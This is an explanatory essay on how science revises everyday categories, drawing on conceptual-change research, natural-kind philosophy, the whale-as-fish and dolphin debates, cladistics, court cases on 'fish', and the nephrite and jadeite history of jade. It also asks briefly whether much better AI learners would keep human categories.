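# How science revises everyday categories, and whether superhuman learners would outgrow human ones

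## What does it mean to revise a category?

Categories are the groupings people use to think and talk about things, such as fish, metal, tree and disease. Philosophers and psychologists call the everyday ones folk categories, and most of these are older than any science. Over the last few centuries scientists have revised many of them. Biologists no longer count whales as fish, mineralogists divide what jewellers sell as jade into two minerals, and physicists distinguish heat from temperature. Historians and philosophers of science study how this happens, and developmental psychologists study whether children go through something similar as they grow up. AI systems also form their own categories from data, and a newer question is whether a system that learned much better than people do would keep the human categories or replace them.

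### Words, concepts, extensions and beliefs

"Revising a category" can mean several things, because the ordinary idea of meaning conflates four things. A word is a sound or a string of letters. A concept is the mental representation someone uses to think about a thing. An extension is the set of things a word or concept applies to. A belief is a thought that someone holds true, and it is built from concepts, so believing that birds fly requires a concept of birds and a concept of flying.

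A category can stay the same while its name, its members or our beliefs about them change. French speakers use a different word, *bébé*, for the category English speakers call "baby". The set of babies changes every day as children are born and others grow up, without anyone changing their mind about what babies are. A new parent who learns how much babies sleep gains a belief about babies but still counts the same children as babies.

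A change in the concept is harder to see. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, retells a conversation between Barbara Dosher and her four-year-old son. He agreed that pigeons have baby pigeons, and added dogs, cows and cats unprompted. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and decided that "worms have short worms". He explained that a baby is a small, helpless version of a bigger creature that has to look after it, whereas a small worm can do about as much as a large one. He said you could call short worms babies, but then you might as well call small rocks baby rocks. His mother used "baby" to mean an animal's offspring. They both applied the word to the same cats and dogs, so she could not have told from those examples that they meant different things by it.

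Carey concedes that the story alone is also consistent with the boy having the adult concept and some odd beliefs about worms. Determining whether his concept differed requires looking at how he used it to explain things. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, Carey (2000) distinguishes a concept's core properties, which explain its other properties, from its peripheral ones. For a young child, being small and helpless makes something a baby. Once the child understands reproduction, smallness and helplessness become side effects of being new offspring. This is conceptual change, which alters the concepts themselves and not only the beliefs stated with them. Chi (2013) contrasts it with filling gaps, where the learner's prior knowledge is incomplete but doesn't conflict with the new material.

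Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, draws the line differently from Carey, using "concept" for the representation alone and "conception" for the information that a thinker stores with it. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles then has the ordinary concept but a faulty conception, since the person is still thinking about the disease that doctors know as inflammation of the joints. Two concepts can also refer to the same thing. Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, and both referred to Venus. On Shea's usage, some of what Carey describes might count as a change of conception only. The disagreement is partly about the word "concept", and both usages fit the facts that people can be badly wrong about a thing while still thinking about it, and that they can keep a word, and most of its uses, while the idea behind it changes.

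### What a category is for

A person sees feathers and a beak, concludes that the animal is a bird, and expects it to fly off if disturbed. The person infers a category from a few observed features, then uses the category to predict features not yet observed. In Carey's example, someone who knows only that aardvarks are mammals can infer that they bear live young.

Some categories let us infer far more about their members than others do. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts "dog", "water" and "hurricane" with "round and green things". The last class includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. We must already know that an object is round and green to put it in this class, and we can infer nothing more about it from its membership.

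Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested how far people trust a category when it conflicts with appearance. They gave 20 Stanford undergraduates 20 sets of three pictures. In one set, the students saw a flamingo and a bat and read that this bird's heart has a right aortic arch only, while this bat's heart has a left one only. They then had to say which was true of a blackbird, drawn to look more like the bat. The students went with the category 86% of the time and rated their confidence at 5.8 on a seven-point scale. A separate group confirmed that appearance conflicted with category, rating the similarity of the look-alikes at 5.49 and of the same-category pairs at 2.46 on another seven-point scale.

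Gelman and Markman used simpler facts for four-year-olds. They told children that a tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and a dolphin pops above the surface to breathe, then asked how a shark breathes. The shark looked like the dolphin, but the experimenter called it a fish. Gelman and Markman concluded that by age four, children can draw the inference from the category even when appearances suggest otherwise. Children that age have also begun to make exceptions for properties such as weight, for which appearance is a better guide.

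In both versions, the researchers supplied the category names. The results therefore show how people use a category once they have it, but provide little evidence of how they would find one. They do show why misclassifying something leads to false expectations, as when someone who thinks dolphins are fish expects them to have gills.

### Natural kinds

The categories that support many such predictions are the usual candidates for natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a kind as natural if it reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Zinc is a standard example. A grouping of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar is clearly not a natural kind. Culinary vegetables and cars made in Germany fall in between, since there are good reasons to group them but those reasons depend on human interests.

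Philosophers disagree about what else a natural kind needs. Most want its members to share properties and to support inference from one member to another, though neither condition is enough. White things, for example, share a property but don't form a kind. Some philosophers also require sharp gaps between kinds. Chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom lies between them. Biological groups often lack such gaps. Khalidi prefers a looser account, in which the members of a kind share a cluster of properties held together by causes, but no single property is required of every member.

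The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill judged a category mainly by how much more there is to discover about its members beyond the traits that define it. Linnaeus had classified plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. This scheme is easy to apply, but Mill complained that plants with the same number seldom have much else in common. Khalidi (2013), in *Naturalizing Kinds*, counts the scheme's rejection as a case of scientists refining their categories to fit real divisions. The same work discusses W. V. Quine, who thought that people are born with a sense of similarity that relies heavily on colour, and that colour matters very little in the structure of the universe. If Quine was right, some folk categories were based on the wrong similarities from the start.

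A grouping can support predictions without being natural. Marriage is a convention, yet in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. It is therefore safest to define a natural kind as a grouping that reflects structure in the world and not *only* the interests of those who use it. Conventionalists would reject even this definition, because they deny that nature favours any classification over another.

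### Forms of revision

People have revised categories in at least five ways:

- Moving a member: Darwin placed humans among the animals.
- Splitting: Galileo divided speed into average velocity and instantaneous velocity.
- Merging: Galileo also gave up Aristotle's division between natural and violent motion.
- Redrawing the boundary: zoologists first picked out vertebrates by the spinal column and now do so by common descent, which lets in some animals without vertebrae.
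- Abandoning the category: physicians dropped the four humors, the bodily fluids by which their predecessors explained health and temperament.

Historical cases are less tidy than the list. A category's boundary can shift because people correct a mistake about one member or because they change the test for membership, and many real cases involve both. The test for being a vertebrate changed, but the word stayed the same and still describes the old test.

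Some of these changes disrupt existing knowledge much more than others. The philosopher Paul Thagard ranked them in 1992, treating a body of knowledge as a network of concepts connected by links such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of". *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) sets out the ranking. The mildest changes add an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale") or a general rule ("whales eat sardines"). Adding new parts, kinds and concepts ranks next. More disruptive changes undo earlier structure, either by collapsing a distinction, as Darwin did with species and varieties, or by moving a whole branch of the hierarchy. The most disruptive change is to the principle that organises the hierarchy, as when Darwin replaced likeness of form with descent.

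Thagard argued that the standard logics of belief revision, which are formal rules for adding and withdrawing beliefs without contradiction, could handle only new instances and new rules. Bozdag and De Benedetto answered with a system that revises networks of concepts instead of sets of beliefs. It reproduces every degree in the ranking except the last. That exception makes sense because the phrase "is a kind of" changed meaning when biologists switched from classifying by form to classifying by descent. A diagram of the links need not show this change, since two people could draw the same tree of animals and disagree about what the branches stand for.

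### Why differentiation is more than adding subcategories

A two-year-old may not tell collies from poodles. After learning the breeds, the child can still use the concept *dog* as before, with new concepts under it. Carey distinguishes such cases from differentiation in the strong sense, in which two concepts replace one and the original is no longer used. Heat and temperature are her main example, because no later theory includes a quantity that is both at once.

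Galileo's distinction between average and instantaneous velocity shows what is wrong with the undivided concept. Suppose two runners start and finish together, but one starts fast and tires, while the other starts slowly and sprints at the end. They are equally fast over the whole race, but the second is faster at the finishing line. Someone with a single concept of speed therefore has to answer both yes and no when asked whether the runners are equally fast. Separating the two concepts gives two questions, each with one answer, and leaves nothing for the undivided concept to explain. People still use the word "fast" for both and rely on context to show which they mean.

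As diSessa and Sherin (1998) point out in *What changes in conceptual change*, how we describe such a change depends on what we take a concept to be. If a concept is a set of instances, differentiation splits one set into two and coalescence joins two sets into one. On that view, dividing dogs into breeds and distinguishing the two velocities look alike, because both split a set. They differ in what happens to the parent concept, which we can see only by asking which explanations still use it.

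Vocabulary is poor evidence of which concepts a writer had. An early writer who has one word where later writers have two may have conflated two concepts, but Carey gives two other possibilities. The writer may have lacked one of the concepts, or may have had both but used one as a stand-in for the other, wrongly believing that the two quantities always rise and fall together. We can tell which is true only from how the writer reasons with the concept.

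Coalescence occurs when people bring under one concept things they had thought were of fundamentally different types. Aristotle held that a falling stone moved by its nature and a thrown stone by force, and he considered these different sorts of event. Galileo treated both simply as motion, and the old distinction disappeared. Coalescence doesn't always erase such distinctions. Children who come to see animals and plants as living things still tell them apart, but now explain both in the same terms.

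When several differentiations and coalescences happen together, some old terms can no longer be translated into the new vocabulary. The historian Thomas Kuhn called this local incommensurability, meaning that a set of interlocking terms in one language has no translation in the other, although the languages share most of their other terms. The classic case is phlogiston, the "principle" that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Modern chemists recognise no such substance, but a modern reader can often work out that Joseph Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen in some passages and oxygen-enriched air in others. Replacing the term with the right modern phrase each time would keep every reference correct, but the reader would no longer see that Priestley grouped these cases together because he thought they shared an essential property. Historians therefore learn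 and teach the old terms much as one would a foreign language, so people can still fully understand a category they no longer use.

### The question about better learners

People made all these revisions with limited observations and computing power. Far more of both might change the categories people have now. This matters in practice because people state most of what they want in folk categories, and a learner that had dropped those categories might have no ready equivalent for a request.

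Khalidi holds that past changes of theory have tended to leave most scientific categories intact while adding some new ones, and thinks scientists are unlikely ever to abandon all the present ones. This is a judgement about what usually happens, and it isn't based on a count. It also concerns categories that scientists had already refined, and human scientists made the revisions, so it may be a weak guide to what a very different learner would do with everyday categories such as *fish* or *tree*.

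Learners that model the same world well may converge on largely the same categories, including many human ones, because they are all picking up the same structure. Alternatively, human categories may suit human senses, memories and needs, so that a learner without those limits drifts further from them as it improves. The answer could also differ between categories. For example, *water* might survive almost any improvement in the learner, while *weed* might survive only where people keep gardens.

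## Why did whales stop being fish, and is "fish" itself a real group?

### When whales were fish

In older English, a fish could be any animal that lived in water. The eighteenth-century writer Oliver Goldsmith listed the whale, the limpet, the tortoise and the oyster among the animals people called fishes, and thought it wisest to follow that usage. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher John Dupré points out traces of it in the words "starfish", "cuttlefish", "crayfish" and "shellfish". The English also called whales and sturgeon royal fish, and readers of the Bible took the great fish that swallowed Jonah to be a whale.

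In the fourth century BCE, Aristotle listed birds, fishes and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as three separate large groups. He knew that dolphins breathe air and suckle their young. So people could already group whales by how their bodies work, but for most purposes they used habitat instead.

The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus still counted whales as fish in the 1756 edition of his *Systema Naturae*, according to the philosopher Henry Taylor's *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears* (2019). In the tenth edition, two years later, Linnaeus moved them to a class he named Mammalia, after the glands that produce milk. Naturalists already knew that whales have lungs and warm blood and suckle their young, so the main change was in which features Linnaeus used to sort animals. Philosophers still disagree about how to describe such a change. Rudolf Carnap thought zoologists had replaced the everyday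 concept with a more useful one, while Joseph LaPorte thinks they settled a question that the old word had left open.

### Maurice v. Judd

Sixty years after Linnaeus classified whales as mammals, New Yorkers were still arguing about whether they were fish, and in December 1818 the question went before a jury. To protect the public from contaminated oil, the state required sellers to have all fish oil gauged, inspected and branded, and inspectors could claim $25 for every barrel that hadn't been. Samuel Judd had bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. An inspector, James Maurice, sued him for the penalty, and Judd argued that whale oil wasn't fish oil.

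According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Maurice's lawyers cited scripture and presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil. Samuel Mitchill, a former US senator who taught natural history and chemistry at Columbia, testified for Judd. He said that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice.

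Mitchill didn't change his mind. In May 1820 he wrote to the exhibitor of a right whale that had just been killed off Sandy Hook. In the letter, reprinted in the Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?*, he told visitors to look for features that he thought would settle the matter for good. The whale had an ear passage like a seal's and eyelids as distinct as a cow's, whereas a fish can never close its eyes. A fish's fin has bony rays that spread like a fan, but the whale's flipper contained a shoulder blade, an arm, a wrist and an imperfect hand, all wrapped in one skin like a hand in a mitten.

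His anatomy was mostly right, but the jury had to decide what the legislators had meant by "fish oil", and a dishonest merchant could adulterate whale oil whether or not whales were fish. Judd asked for a new trial. The judge, Richard Riker, knew that a new bill on fish oil was pending and put off his decision. The new act limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker took this as a sign that the old act had covered whale oil, and refused Judd's request. Maurice then resigned because he thought the narrower job was worth too little.

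Mitchill's side eventually won. By 1851 Herman Melville could have the narrator of *Moby-Dick* take "the good old fashioned ground that a whale is a fish". Burnett's *Trying leviathan* introduces the history of the trial with this line.

### Classification by descent

Linnaeus sorted animals by likeness. Darwin later explained why certain traits occur together. Animals with milk also tend to have lungs, warm blood and eyelids because they inherited all these traits from a common ancestor. After Darwin, many zoologists grouped animals by descent but still separated off any branch that had come to look very different from its relatives.

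The German entomologist Willi Hennig proposed in 1950 that they drop the second standard. On this approach, which biologists call cladistics, two species are close relatives if they share a recent ancestor, however different they look. Taylor calls it by far the dominant approach to groups above the level of species. It depends on telling apart three sorts of group:

- A clade, or monophyletic group, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals are a clade.
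- A paraphyletic group is an ancestor with some but not all of its descendants.
- A polyphyletic group takes members from separate branches and leaves out the ancestors that connect them. Birds and bats together would be one, since their last common ancestor couldn't fly.

Hennig also changed what counts as evidence. A feature that two species share is evidence for a clade only if it first arose in the common ancestor of that clade. Milk is evidence that cows and whales belong to a clade without frogs, because it arose in their lineage after the split from the frogs' lineage. Gills are not evidence that sharks and salmon belong to a clade without frogs and cows, because the distant ancestors of frogs and cows had gills too, and sharks and salmon have only kept them.

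### Seven animals and six clades

Biologists often write a family tree as nested brackets, each pair enclosing the descendants of one ancestor. Here is a small one:

(lamprey, (shark, (salmon, (lungfish, (frog, (cow, whale))))))

Among the cow, frog, lungfish, salmon, shark and lamprey, the whale's closest relative is the cow, because whales descend from hoofed mammals that lived on land. The frog, another vertebrate with four-legged ancestors, is the next closest. The lungfish, a freshwater animal with both gills and lungs, follows. The salmon's line split off before the lungfish's line separated from that of the land vertebrates, so a lungfish shares a more recent ancestor with a cow than with a salmon, even though it looks much more like the salmon. The shark's line split off earlier still, and the lamprey's, which never had jaws, split off first.

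A clade is an ancestor and everything that descends from it. If a family tree splits in two at each branching, seven animals on it have six common ancestors, so they form only six clades with more than one member.

| Last common ancestor of | Members of the clade |
|---|---|
| cow and whale | cow, whale |
| frog and cow | frog, cow, whale |
| lungfish and cow | lungfish, frog, cow, whale |
| salmon and cow | salmon, lungfish, frog, cow, whale |
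| shark and cow | shark, salmon, lungfish, frog, cow, whale |
| lamprey and cow | all seven |

English speakers today would use "fish" for the lamprey, the shark, the salmon and the lungfish, but no row of the table contains just those four. The smallest clade with both the salmon and the lungfish, in the fourth row, also includes the frog, the cow and the whale. The larger clades further down add the shark and the lamprey but still include those three animals. One could restrict the word to the ray-finned fishes, the large clade that includes salmon, trout and tuna, but then sharks, lampreys and lungfish would no longer be fish.

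Fish are therefore a paraphyletic group, made up of all the vertebrates except the branch that moved onto land. Adding whales back doesn't fix this, because millions of generations of walking animals, which nobody calls fish, separate whales from their fish ancestors. Whales and fish together make a polyphyletic group.

Mitchill's remark is truer than he could have known. A whale is exactly as much a fish as a man is, since both belong to the branch that went ashore. If "fish" names a clade that includes both salmon and lungfish, then people are fish too. "You are a fish" is the opening line of a letter to the editors of Inference.

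Linnaeus moved whales out of the fish without any theory of descent, and he kept a class for the fish that remained. Descent later gave a much better reason for grouping whales with cows, but it also undermined the class of fish, because a group that includes all fish and every descendant of their common ancestor also includes whales. Whales can't be excluded for being too distant from other fish either. By one set of estimates, guppies and dolphins last shared an ancestor about 435 million years ago, and guppies and sharks about 473 million years ago, so any cutoff that excluded dolphins for being too distantly related to guppies would also exclude sharks.

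### Reptiles and trees

Several other familiar groups have the same problem. Crocodiles are more closely related to pigeons than to lizards, so a clade that includes crocodiles and lizards must also include birds. The everyday category "reptile" excludes birds, so it is paraphyletic. Many biologists have kept the name but extended it to include birds. Monkeys are another example, because some monkeys are more closely related to apes than to other monkeys.

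Trees are further from being a clade than fish are. A palm is more closely related to wheat than to an oak, and an apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. The smallest clade that contains palms, oaks and pines also contains every grass and dandelion. Removing one branch from a clade leaves the everyday group "fish", but removing one branch can't leave only the trees, because tall trunks have evolved in many separate lines and small plants have evolved from woody ones. Knowing that a plant is a tree tells us about shade, timber and nesting places, but very little about its flowers or seeds.

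### Dupré and Taylor on whether whales are fish

Dupré had argued in an earlier paper that whales count as fish. In *Are Whales Fish?*, first published in 1999, he took this back, though not because he thought zoologists had shown he was wrong.

Dupré begins with the supposedly scientific definition of a fish as a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills, which doesn't fit the animals it is meant for. Some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings, and one lungfish, *Protopterus*, gets only 10% of its oxygen from the water through its gills. Dupré doubts that its descendants would stop being fish if they lost their gills altogether. Biologists also have little reason to group jawless, cartilaginous and bony fishes together and leave everything else out. The word "whale" doesn't match a scientific group either, since dolphins and porpoises belong to the same order as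 whales and most people exclude them only because they are too small. Dupré concludes that both words belong to ordinary language, and that a zoologist couldn't discover whether a whale is a fish.

On his account, the change was in how people talk. Almost all educated speakers now refuse to call a whale a fish, and he thinks usage decides what an ordinary word like "fish" covers. By this reasoning, whales used to be fish and no longer are, though the animals themselves didn't change. He still thinks people changed their usage for a bad reason, because they assumed that a mammal can't also be a fish. Children could just as well learn that whales are "mammalian fish" and still know that they are warm-blooded and suckle their young.

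This position is consistent, but it makes any well-established folk category hard to criticise. If usage settles what belongs in the category, speakers in 1750 and speakers today are equally right, and Dupré can object only to how the usage changed.

Taylor holds that a good classification must serve some interest at least as well as any rival, not merely be in use. Two good classifications can still group the same things differently. A school photographer sorts children by height and a cook sorts them by what they can eat, and neither grouping is the only correct one. But astrologers count the Sun and Moon as planets in order to predict people's lives, and their classification fails because no grouping of celestial bodies could do that.

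Taylor then looks for a biological interest that the category of fish might serve. The category works poorly for tracing how a feature evolved, because it leaves out some of the descendants. Fish share some genetic constraints on how their bodies can vary, but land vertebrates inherited the same constraints from the same ancestor. Fish also live in too many different ways to share a set of evolutionary pressures. For each of these purposes, the category is either useless or less useful than a clade.

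Taylor argues that if biologists have no category of fish, it doesn't follow that they classify whales as non-fish, since they don't classify herring as fish either. Similarly, "beautiful painting" isn't a scientific category, but nobody infers that science has shown *The Last Supper* not to be beautiful. Taylor agrees with Dupré on this point but rejects the argument from warm tuna. Biologists no longer expect every member of a group to share a set of defining features, so the lack of a neat definition can't be what disqualifies fish.

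Taylor also wants to drop both versions of the everyday category. People stopped counting whales as fish to agree with a scientific discovery, but Taylor argues that there was no such discovery, so the modern usage doesn't do what it was adopted to do. The old usage, which included whales, doesn't suit even whalers. They care about how an animal swims and where it lives, but they hunt whales and don't need a category that also covers herring and mackerel.

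The biological half of this argument is much stronger than the everyday half. Taylor tests the modern word against people's reason for removing whales from it, not their reason for having the word. People use "fish" when they shop, keep aquariums or say what they don't eat, and the category could serve those interests well even if people removed whales from it by mistake. Taylor allows that there may be uses the paper doesn't examine. *Maurice v. Judd* suggests one for the older category, since an inspector of oils had a reason to treat whale oil and cod oil alike even if no whaler did.

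### The argument about dolphins

The question came up again in June 2021, when Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued in a Twitter thread that dolphins are fish whether the word refers to descent or to features that matter to people. In the first case, he argued, all mammals are fish, and in the second, the word naturally means the animals that swim. He called the definitional gymnastics needed to exclude dolphins "staggering".

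The programmer Zack Davis (2021), in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, answered that a category packs many predictions into a short word, and that descent is useful because it predicts so much. Davis's *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) explains that an animal's genome is a common cause of its other features. If we know nothing about an animal, seeing a blowhole makes it more likely that it has flippers. Once we know that it has dolphin DNA, seeing the blowhole doesn't help us predict flippers, because the DNA already accounts for both. Knowing that it is a dolphin also lets us predict things that nobody had in mind when they first named dolphins, such as the number of bones in the skeleton or the habit of sleeping with half the brain at a time. If we knew only that it had fins and swam, we could predict little else about it.

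Soares largely agreed with these points and said the thread had been half a joke, but still disliked paraphyletic groups, which seemed to "lack the courage of their convictions". Biologists classify whales as even-toed hoofed mammals because of their ancestry, and by the same reasoning whales are also lobe-finned fish, the clade that includes lungfish and all land vertebrates. Soares also doubted that people watching an ocean documentary gain anything from a word that groups lungfish with lampreys but excludes sea turtles.

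Davis treats descent as a good guide to which animals are alike overall, not as a principle that categories must obey, and sometimes other facts matter more. Land vertebrates acquired so many new features that it makes sense to have a word for their relatives that didn't. Those relatives are also connected on the evolutionary tree. The lines from a salmon and a shark back to their common ancestor pass only through fish, while a dolphin's line back to the same ancestor passes through land mammals. Davis thinks people often sensed such differences before they knew about evolution. The German word for a bat, *Fledermaus*, means "flutter mouse" and goes back to Old High German, whose speakers apparently saw this flying animal as something like a mouse.

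Davis has the better argument about dolphins, at least for anyone who wants to know more about them than the fact that they swim. A vet treating a sick dolphin, for example, should start from what is true of mammals. "Fish" is less clearly the best grouping for everything else in the sea, because which category predicts best depends on what one is trying to predict. The category works well for predicting a lungfish's shape and whether it can live in a tank, but someone tracing the history of its genes would do better to group it with the cow.

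Soares also worried about what people lose when experts improve a word. The part of the thread that Soares still fully endorsed was a warning about people who offer to refine your concepts, because "sometimes they are here to steal them". English speakers no longer have the short word they once had for everything that swims. Davis agreed that such a word would be useful and didn't object to giving "fish" a second meaning, just as "water" sometimes includes ice and sometimes doesn't. But Davis thought it would be a mistake to abolish the narrower meaning that millions of people already use.

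### What keeps the word in use

Dupré compares the category of fish to that of onions. Cooks group certain plants together because they flavour stews, and the plants have properties that make them good for this, though botanists have found no reason to group just those plants. Fishmongers and fishery officials have similar reasons for grouping animals that people take from the water. They often want a category wider than the zoologist's old class of fish, one that includes clams and shrimp.

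Under California law, "fish" can include a bumble bee for some purposes. The California Court of Appeal explained why in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022). The state's Fish and Game Code had long defined "fish" to include mollusks and crustaceans. In 1969 legislators added invertebrates and amphibians so that officials could control the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges and frogs. In 1984 they passed an endangered species act that protected birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants. The act did not list insects separately or define "fish".

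When the state's Fish and Game Commission made four bumble bee species candidates for protection, almond growers and other farm groups sued. They argued that the 1969 definition of "fish" couldn't apply to the act, because the act lists amphibians separately, which would be pointless if "fish" already included them. They also pointed out that legislators had removed the word "invertebrates" from the bill in 1984 before passing it. Even if the definition did apply, they argued, it was meant for animals that live in water. The trial court agreed with them.

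The appeal judges reversed that decision in May 2022. They accepted that a fish, in everyday speech, lives in water, and that the legal definition was ambiguous about this. They relied heavily on the Trinity bristle snail, a land animal that the commission had listed as rare in 1980. The snail is plainly not a bird, mammal, amphibian or reptile, so it could have qualified only as a fish. Because the 1984 act expressly kept the earlier listings, the judges concluded that legislators had already accepted one land invertebrate as a "fish", and that the commission could therefore list others, including bees. They explained the missing word "invertebrates" by noting that state agencies had told the legislators that the existing definition already covered these animals.

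In September 2022 the California Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye wrote that this neither endorsed nor rejected the ruling, but predicted that some people would still take it to mean that bumble bees are legally fish. She added that legislators could amend the statute.

In 1818 Maurice's side won by appealing to what people commonly meant by "fish oil", while in 2022 the judges set aside the common meaning of "fish" for a technical one. Both courts had to decide what a law covered, and examining the animal more closely could not have settled that. The bees became candidates again on 30 September 2022, according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Updates to the legal status of bumble bees in California*. They were still candidates, with the same protection as endangered species, when the department published guidance on conserving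 them on 24 July 2026.

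## Why is jade one thing to jewellers and two to mineralogists?

English speakers stopped calling whales fish after zoologists did. But when a chemist showed in the nineteenth century that the name "jade" covered two distinct materials, jewellers kept selling both as jade.

### Two materials that look alike

The two materials are nephrite and jadeite. Nephrite is a rock that consists of tiny fibres of tremolite or actinolite, minerals in the amphibole group. Jadeite is a mineral in the pyroxene group. Their formulas share only silicon and oxygen:

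- Tremolite, the usual mineral in nephrite: Ca₂Mg₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂. In actinolite, iron replaces some of the magnesium.
- Jadeite: NaAlSi₂O₆.

In both groups, silicon and oxygen atoms form long chains, single in pyroxenes and double in amphiboles. The metal atoms between the chains are sodium and aluminium in jadeite, and calcium and magnesium in tremolite.

A buyer sees little of this. Jadeite and nephrite both come as dense masses of very small crystals, which makes them hard to break and lets carvers cut fine detail. Both polish well, let some light through, and come in white and many greens. Newnham (1981), in *Jade*, rates jadeite at 7 on the Mohs scale of scratch hardness and nephrite at 6½, though nephrite is generally tougher. Jadeite is also about 10% denser. Polished nephrite has a waxy lustre and fine jadeite an almost glassy one, so someone who handles both every day has a fair chance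 of telling them apart by eye.

### Damour's analyses

The French chemist Alexis Damour analysed the two materials eighteen years apart. He first analysed a milky white piece cut in India, probably from Chinese stone. He reported in 1845, and more fully in 1846, that its composition was closest to tremolite, and suggested that collectors label such pieces "compact tremolite". Damour's text, reprinted in *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), mentions two earlier chemical analyses of nephrite, by Karsten and Rammelsberg, with conflicting results, although the gemologist Richard Hughes calls Damour's the first in *Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* (2012).

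In 1860 French and British soldiers looted the Summer Palace outside Beijing, and bright green Chinese carvings began to reach Paris. Damour wanted to know whether they differed from white jade in anything but colour. In *Notice et analyse sur le jade vert* (1863), he reported that they did, and named the new mineral *jadéite*. He was right that it was a separate mineral but wrongly classed it with a group of silicates called wernerites, and mineralogists took decades to move it to the pyroxenes.

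Both "jade" and "nephrite" go back to a green stone that the Spanish found people using in Mexico and Central America in the sixteenth century. They thought it cured pains in the side and called it *piedra de ijada*, stone of the loin, which became *lapis nephriticus* in Latin. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whose history of the words Hughes quotes, identifies that stone as jadeite. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, the American sources had disappeared by the mid-seventeenth century, and Europeans began using the name for carvings arriving from China. These carvings were nephrite, and the geologist A. G. Werner gave the Chinese material that name in 1780. He had thus attached "nephrite" to the wrong stone 65 years before Damour, whom Liu and colleagues blame for the mistake. Damour later coined "jadeite", a version of the old name, for the mineral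 that Hacking identifies as the original stone.

### Putnam, LaPorte and the Chinese evidence

Hilary Putnam made jade a standard example in philosophy in 1975, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He argued that a word like "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as our samples, the stuff in our lakes and rivers, even while nobody knows what that stuff is. He imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ, and held that this liquid isn't water.

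Jade looks like a counterexample because one word covers two minerals with different compositions. Putnam answered that Chinese speakers had used their word for both minerals without recognising a difference, so the samples included both. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, we would say there are two kinds of water.

LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that Putnam got the history of jade wrong, an argument Neil Levy sets out in a 2004 review of the book. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before they met jadeite, and knew it well enough to see at once that the new stone was different. By Putnam's reasoning they should have refused to call it jade, but after some debate they did call it jade. LaPorte concludes that here, as with whales, the old word had left the question open, and that either answer would have been correct.

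Chinese sources support much of this. Douglas (2005), in *A Review of Some Recent Research on Early Chinese Jades*, confirms that early carvers mainly chose nephrite. Jadeite came later, from Burma. Liu and colleagues cite research by Sun Laichen showing that people in Yunnan, on the Burmese border, were calling jadeite *fei cui*, "kingfisher", by 1719, which was 144 years before Damour's analysis. The scholar Ji Yun, who died in 1805, recalled that people had not at first counted *fei cui* as jade, but that it had since become a precious jade costing far more than "real jade".

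Ji Yun's remark fits LaPorte's order of events. It is weaker evidence that the two stones were eventually treated as equals, because Ji Yun still contrasts the newly arrived stone with real jade. The wording also comes from a machine translation, so a single phrase can't support much.

A bigger problem is that Chinese has no exact equivalent of "jade". The usual candidate, *yù*, also covers agate, jasper, turquoise and lapis lazuli. The four great jades of Chinese tradition include turquoise and Dushan jade, which consists mainly of the minerals anorthite and zoisite and was in use by 6000 BCE. If *yù* already included stones like these, admitting jadeite was not much like deciding to call XYZ water, because the word had never depended on a single composition.

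Levy has a related doubt. Chinese speakers distinguish nephrite from jadeite at least some of the time, so calling both jade may mean no more than calling a koala a bear.

Neither philosopher's account fits the European word "jade". Both start from Chinese speakers and nephrite, but the first stones that Europeans called jade were jadeite from the Americas. If those first samples fixed the word's meaning, Chinese nephrite is not jade.

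Putnam's view accommodates this better than its critics often allow. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, points out that Putnam let sameness depend on interests. Two samples are the same liquid if they share important physical properties, and which properties are important depends on what people want to know. A jeweller and a mineralogist could then disagree about whether two carvings are the same stuff without either being wrong. This reconciles Putnam's view with the history of jade, but weakens it by making it compatible with almost anything jewellers might have done.

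### What the accounts predict

Suppose a dealer offers a stone that looks and feels like jade but is neither nephrite nor jadeite. If the samples were all nephrite and jadeite, and composition determines what counts as jade, people should refuse to call the stone jade once they learn what it is. LaPorte would expect them to decide whether to call it jade, and would not count either choice as a mistake.

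Wikforss (2005), in *Naming natural kinds*, lists "jade" with "air" and "sand" as words that are meant to name a natural kind but don't, and suggests returning to the idea that descriptions give such words their meaning. On that view, the new stone is jade if it fits the description. Arguably, though, "jade" still works as a natural-kind term, but for an everyday kind rather than a chemical one. Speakers expect pieces of jade to have more in common than they could list, and they use the category to predict and explain how a piece will behave. So they should hesitate to call the new stone jade even if it fits every description they can give.

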